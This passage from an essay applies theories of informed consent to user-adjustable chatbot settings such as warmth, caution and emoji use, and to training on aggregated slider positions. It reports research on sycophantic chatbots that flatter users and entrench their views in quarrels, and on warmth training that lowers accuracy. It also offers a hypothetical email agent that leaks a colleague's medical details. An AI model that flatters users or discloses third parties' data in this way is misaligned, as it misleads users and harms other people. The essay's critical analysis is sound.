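Step 1 is the provider's own claim, and the later steps use it to argue against the provider. Taken literally, steps 2 and 3 are too strong, because they imply that if a user misses one material consequence, her choice justifies nothing, not even the kinder wording she asked for and got. It is more plausible to judge each consequence separately. Her choice then justifies the kinder wording, which she foresaw, but not the extra errors, which she didn't. This version of step 2 is enough to support step 4.

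### When a provider needs consent

Many of an assistant's trade-offs don't need the user's consent, contrary to the assumption in Step 1. In medicine, consent permits acts that would otherwise wrong the patient, such as cutting into her body. A company that leaves emoji out of every reply wrongs nobody, whether or not it offers a setting. Even in medicine, small matters need little explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a busy nurse who realizes that a patient knows very little about blood draws, but who does not owe him a long account of the remote risks of a clean needle.

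According to the same entry, consent must meet higher standards when the risk is greater, when the decision is important or depends on disputed values, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest. Providers of warm chatbots may have such a conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,604 people read or discussed an AI's advice about a quarrel. People rated sycophantic advice 9% higher in quality than advice that challenged them, and they were more willing to use the sycophantic AI again. If a warmth setting also makes a chatbot more sycophantic, the provider gains when users choose More and has a motive to say little about the drawbacks.

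### Authorizing a change or merely going along with it

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) define informed consent as an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it when she intentionally authorizes a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. This is one of the most demanding of the main theories of consent. Faden and Beauchamp were writing about medicine and research, so applying their definition to chatbots extends it.

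People can easily overlook the last condition, authorization. Faden and Beauchamp describe a patient, John, who goes along with a treatment because his doctor ordered it. John has not authorized the treatment, because he never used his own authority to permit it. To authorize an act, a person must knowingly permit someone else to do it and knowingly accept some responsibility for the result. A user who moves a warmth slider probably thinks she is picking a tone of voice. She has not authorized wrong answers if it never occurs to her that she is accepting some responsibility for them.

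Faden and Beauchamp describe a second sense of "informed consent", which means only that someone followed an institution's rules. They illustrate the difference with 19-year-old twins, one of whom needs a kidney. Her sister Carol has thought about donating for years, understands the operation and agrees to it. But the legal age of consent for surgery in their state is 21, so her autonomous consent does not count under the rules. With software, the opposite probably happens more often. A user can satisfy the rules by clicking "I agree" under terms that make her responsible for her settings, without understanding what those settings do. The provider could then correctly claim that she consented in the legal sense, even though she did not authorize the errors.

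This account does not require anyone to explain the setting. A physician who becomes a patient may already know all she needs to know, and so may an experienced user.

### Accounts that require less understanding

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) argues that valid consent requires much less understanding. A person must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. The third requires only that she and the other party share an understanding of what she is permitting them to do.

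In one test case, a patient named Vincent agrees to let a doctor take a sample of muscle with a needle. He pictures the thin needle used for blood tests, but she uses a much wider one. If both took "needle" to mean any medical needle, his consent is valid, even though he would have refused had he seen it. If he took the word to mean a hypodermic needle and she meant the wide one, they failed to communicate and he consented to nothing. The word "warmer" could be misunderstood in the same way. A user may take it to mean friendlier wording, while the provider means a model trained to validate people's feelings.

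Millum and Bromwich treat risks separately, arguing that a person can give valid consent without knowing all of them. In another of their examples, Miguel joins a trial of an experimental injection. His doctor tells him about risks A and B, but there is also a risk that no scientist has suspected. Miguel's consent is still valid, because otherwise nobody could consent to an experiment. If the doctor knows about risk C and conceals it, Miguel's consent is invalid. He is ignorant of a risk in both cases, so Millum and Bromwich conclude that his ignorance does not explain the difference. The doctor who conceals risk C takes control of a decision that belongs to Miguel.

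The doctor does not have to guess at unusual concerns, however. If Miguel is terrified of beards and the lead researcher has one, his consent is still valid, because the doctor had no reason to think it would matter to Miguel.

The table applies the two accounts to a warmth setting that makes answers less accurate, assuming that the user meets all the other conditions.

| Situation | Consent according to Faden and Beauchamp | Consent according to Millum and Bromwich |
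|---|---|---|
| The provider explains the cost and the user understands it | Valid | Valid |
| The provider explains it clearly, but the user doesn't take it in | Probably invalid | Valid |
| Nobody knows about the cost | Depends on how much understanding is "substantial" | Valid |
| The provider knows about the cost and hides it | Invalid | Invalid |
| The provider hides it, but the user has learned of it elsewhere | Valid | Valid |

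Providers can rely on the third row less than it seems. Millum and Bromwich specify that the ignorance of Miguel's doctor is not due to negligence. Researchers have now published evidence that warmth training can make models less accurate, so a provider that never checks its own warmth setting would find it hard to claim that its ignorance is not negligent.

The second row is the most disputed. Millum and Bromwich conclude in a later article, *Informed Consent* (2021), that researchers may sometimes enroll willing participants who have not understood everything they ought to be told. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a difficulty for views that base consent on preventing deception. A doctor who discovers that her patient has misunderstood a crucial risk should try to explain it again, even if her first explanation was excellent and clearly honest. Similarly, a provider whose own research shows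 that users think the More setting changes only the tone should reword the menu, even if its help page is accurate.

Manson and O'Neill (2007) also reject the idea that consent rests on full information. They describe consent as an act of communication by which a person waives particular rights, obligations or prohibitions in a specific way. They argue that it can never be completely specific, and that more detail does not always make it ethically better. A user who chooses "More warmth" waives any complaint about chatty sympathy, but she does not waive her expectation that the assistant will try to tell her the truth, unless the provider made clear that choosing the setting meant giving that up too.

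These accounts therefore conflict with step 2 to different degrees, and they differ about a user who ignored a clear warning. Under all of them, a provider that hid a drawback from a user cannot defend it by pointing to that user's choice.

### How often users fail to understand

Step 3 is more certain for a small rise in errors, which users can hardly detect, than for changes in emoji or length, which they can see. People seem to have misjudged how strong the traits were in chatbots they designed. But researchers have apparently not tested how well people predict a labeled slider's side effects, so "often" in step 3 is partly an inference.

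Telling users about the side effects may not be enough to make their consent informed. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which examines consent to social robots, argues that people must be able to absorb information before their consent counts as informed. It adds that experts owe others an accessible explanation when a technology is complex or risky.

Even good explanations may be too much work to read if there are many of them. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) argues that too many organizations hold people's data for them to manage their privacy with each one separately. Many harms also come from data that adds up over time, so no single decision looks dangerous. Someone who uses three AI assistants similarly has three menus to learn, and to relearn whenever a company changes its model. A year of flattering replies could also distort how she judges her own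 work, even if no single reply does her any harm.

Solove calls the situation a dilemma because the obvious remedy, deciding for people, takes away their freedom to choose even more directly. He later proposed a compromise in *Murky Consent* (2024), which treats most consent to data use as a fiction that should grant only weak and limited permission, subject to legal safeguards. For a warmth slider, this could mean that a user's choice permits any change of tone but not an error rate above a published limit.

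*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) notes that traditional consent assumes a specific request, foreseeable consequences and the possibility of reversal, and argues that generative AI disrupts all three when it uses personal data. The consequences of moving a slider may be just as hard to foresee, but the user can move it back, which is an advantage over data collection.

### Drivers who know nothing about engines

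Step 2 requires only knowledge of consequences. Drivers who don't know how an engine works still know what the brake pedal does, and nobody thinks their decision to drive is any less their own. If switching on the heated seats made the braking distance 50% longer, and the manual didn't mention it, drivers could fairly say they had never agreed to weaker brakes.

Road safety also depends only partly on what car buyers choose. Few buyers could judge the strength of a car's frame, so governments set minimum standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case in research on anonymized health records, where the main danger is a security breach. Few patients can assess that risk, so good security and legal safeguards may protect them better than asking for their consent. One person also can't easily assess an assistant's error rate, so a minimum standard of accuracy at every setting might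 protect users better than a warning.

### Changing the setting back

Unlike a surgical patient, a user can reverse her choice of setting in seconds. She may therefore not need to understand a setting before choosing it, because she can gain the understanding that step 2 requires by using it. This reply largely succeeds for effects she can see.

But first impressions can mislead. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a Llama model steered to different levels of warmth. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had its own experiences. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

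In the first conversation, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Across the month, people with relationship-seeking versions felt about 6 points sadder than the others when their conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster. The month of use did not discernibly improve participants' mental or social health. Someone who tries such a setting for one evening will therefore probably overestimate how much she will enjoy it later, and by then she may be more reluctant to give it up. The trial tested much more than a friendly tone, so a mild warmth slider may have weaker effects.

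Changing a setting back also does not undo what people did while it was on. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common kind, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could change how they used the assistant afterward, but the recipients had already read the messages.

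Users have no reason to reverse a setting if they never notice the harm. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic version were afterward more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. To the user, the chatbot's replies would feel like good advice. The sycophantic version was also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might have prompted the user to reconsider.

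Finally, when a user moves a slider back mid-conversation, the earlier replies remain in the model's input. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give people control. It examines whether they can revise an earlier direction, which is a stricter test of reversibility than whether the slider can be moved back.

If a provider discovers too late that a setting caused errors, it can still undo some of the damage. Millum and Bromwich note that whether consent was valid matters when its effects can be reversed. Someone who gave away her leaf blower because she misheard the request can fairly ask for it back. By the same reasoning, the provider should tell everyone who used the setting about the errors, so that they can recheck the answers they relied on.

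### Leaving the decision to the provider

Many people would rather not think about trade-offs, and it can be reasonable to let someone else handle them. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize her doctor to make every treatment decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, bioethicists usually dislike such blanket permission but find it easier to accept if the patient can take back control whenever she asks. A user who picks Friendly and trusts the company to work out the details can still take back control.

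A user who delegates still needs the provider to be honest, because she relies on it to look for side effects and to tell her about any that matter. Delegation also makes the provider's conflict of interest more serious. Sharma and colleagues warn that deference, though not harmful in itself, can create a potential for harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. In it, Anthropic also commits to being open, for example in the reports that accompany new models, about ways Claude's behavior departs from what Anthropic intended. Users choosing a setting need the same openness about the setting itself, in the menu, since few people read a technical report before adjusting an assistant's tone.

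A provider can also fail people by following their instructions too literally. The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) criticizes assistants that respect autonomy merely by complying with every prompt unless a safety rule forbids it. It accepts immediate preferences as a guide for tasks such as coding, but not for emotional support, which can have lasting effects on what a person believes and relies on. It also acknowledges the opposite risk, that the guidance it proposes could become paternalistic.

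### Keeping the default

Someone who never opens the menu still gets a particular mix of warmth, caution and accuracy. *The Privacy Fallacy* argues that declining to make a choice about personal data is itself a choice, and that people constantly have to make such choices unprepared. Most Bing Chat users stayed on the default mode, and they probably understood it no better than those who switched understood the alternatives.

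If poor understanding weakens the claim that a user consented to a chosen setting, it weakens the same claim about the default at least as much. The woman with the business plan at least knew she wanted less warmth, whereas a user on the default may have expressed no preference. A provider that removed its sliders because users misunderstand them would therefore not gain anyone's consent.

A provider might say that it can presume consent to the default. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two things this could mean. One is that silent users have actually agreed, which is false because no custom treats leaving a menu unopened as agreement. The other is that most of them would have agreed if asked. That could be true, but the provider would need evidence, which it could get by explaining the trade-off to a sample of users and seeing which setting they chose.

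### Emoji, warmth and caution

The argument is very weak when applied to an emoji setting, because the stakes are very low and the user can see the effect and correct a mistake at once. A user who chooses Less and still gets an occasional emoji has misjudged the amount, but no one has wronged her.

Warmth is different if it makes the answers less accurate. Suppose a provider finds that a warmer setting produces about four extra wrong answers per hundred, roughly what the Oxford researchers measured when they trained GPT-4o to be warm. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes three legal standards for what doctors must tell patients, and each would give a different result here.

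| Standard | What a doctor must mention | What it would mean for a warmth setting |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | What doctors customarily mention | Very little, unless AI companies adopt a custom of reporting such costs |
| Reasonable person | What a reasonable patient would find pertinent | The extra errors, at least for people who ask about health or money |
| Individual | What this patient would find pertinent, given her own aims | The extra errors for a patient, but perhaps not for a poet |

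The reasonable-person standard seems the best fit for a menu that millions of people share. Software could also come closer to the individual standard than a printed form can, by showing a warning when someone on a warm setting asks about medication.

With that warning, a user can accept the errors for herself, perhaps because she talks to the assistant mainly for company and checks anything important elsewhere. But she can't accept them on behalf of other people. If the setting also makes the assistant take her side in every quarrel, her sister may have to wait longer for an apology.

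Other people's interests matter even more when the user turns down caution. Millum and Bromwich explain that consent changes the rights of two parties only in relation to each other. A patient who lets her doctor draw blood does not permit anyone else to do it, and she can't consent on behalf of another patient. But according to *Advance research directives*, if she lets the doctor do something to her, a third person no longer has a duty or a right to stop it. That person's own rights do not change.

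Suppose a manager tells his email agent to stop asking for permission, and it sends a colleague's medical details to a client. Better labels would help him avoid this mistake, but even if he had predicted the setting's effects perfectly, his choice could not justify disclosing the colleague's details, and he would be more to blame for it. The objection here is to step 1, not step 3.

The provider shouldn't be able to pass all the blame to the manager either. *Agentic AI* (2025) questions whether people can give informed consent to the actions of an agent that operates by itself and deals with many others. It uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the blame falls on a person who had little real control. The manager wanted fewer interruptions. If the provider knew that the setting also made the agent share files more freely and didn't tell him, it bears much of the responsibility.

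Limits on such settings can also be too strict. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compared seven ways of adapting a model to each user's sensitivity to toxic language. It warns that very permissive adaptation could weaken safeguards or amplify abuse, while very strict adaptation could suppress dialect, or insults that a group has reclaimed. The novelist with her fictional poisoner has a good case for fewer refusals, as long as the replies don't help anyone poison a real person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) found that optimizing a model for individual preferences can make it less safe, so a provider can't assume the limits will hold at every setting without testing them.

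### Treating many users' settings as a vote

A company could use its users' slider positions to choose a new default or train the next model. Each user was adjusting her own assistant, but an error that affected one person could now affect everyone. The company might still call the result democratic, since it would reflect what millions of people chose.

On the slider between helpfulness and caution described in the section on theory, equal weights give 0.71 of each. Suppose 100 users all want an even balance. Sixty of them choose a helpfulness weight of 0.5. The other 40 wrongly believe that the slider leans toward caution, so they choose 0.75 to correct for it. The average is 0.6, and the company concludes that people value helpfulness 1.5 times as much as caution. Its new default has a helpfulness of 0.83 and a caution of 0.55, which nobody wanted. If 20 of the 40 had erred in each direction,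 their mistakes would have canceled out. Collecting more data reduces the effect of such random errors, but it doesn't correct for a misunderstanding that many users share.

When people really disagree, the company has to decide how to combine their answers. For example, 60 users might want a weight of 0.2 and 40 might want 0.9.

| Rule | Resulting weight |
|---|---|
| Take the average | 0.48 |
| Follow the majority | 0.2 |
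| Keep the largest gap between anyone's wish and the result as small as possible | 0.55 |
| Let each user keep her own setting | 0.2 or 0.9 |

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such rules, including letting users choose for themselves, express different moral priorities. The company can't determine from the data which rule to use. The paper suggests that when the stakes are high, the rule and any safety limits may need public participation or institutional approval as well as good predictive performance.

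A slider position also doesn't show how much the user cares. One person may have moved it out of curiosity and another because she can't work otherwise. *MixDPO* (2026) observes that methods for learning from diverse preferences generally treat them as equally strong or equally reliable. Some people may not have a settled preference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who hold several priorities at once and may be unable to say which of two outcomes is better. In their model, letting people report that they are undecided can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately. Most sliders have no position for "undecided", so the users who stay at the default include people who like it, people who can't decide and people who have never seen the menu.

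The model's behavior can distort the data too. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found that a model adapted more readily to values such as concern for others than to values such as personal success. A user who cares about success might have to push a slider further to get the same change, and the company would then think her views were more extreme than they are.

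The assistant may itself shape people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems inevitably influence the preferences they are supposed to follow, so developers should also ask which kinds of influence are acceptable. Users' approval is a poor guide to which kinds are acceptable, because Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

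A company that wants to know what its users value would do better to ask them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) recommends asking about specific values while presenting the trade-offs, such as a loss of accuracy. It also warns that combining everyone's answers into a single reward model can erase minority views.

The company would also need permission to train on users' slider positions. A user who sets her own assistant's warmth has not agreed to let that choice shape other people's assistants. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) calls for users' explicit awareness and consent whenever a model adapts to them, and *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* adds that they must be able to withdraw consent. In the latter study, participants' raw value profiles were kept private because their consent did not cover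 publication. Withdrawal would be harder to offer for training on slider positions, because a user can move her slider back but can't easily remove its old position from a model that has already learned from it.
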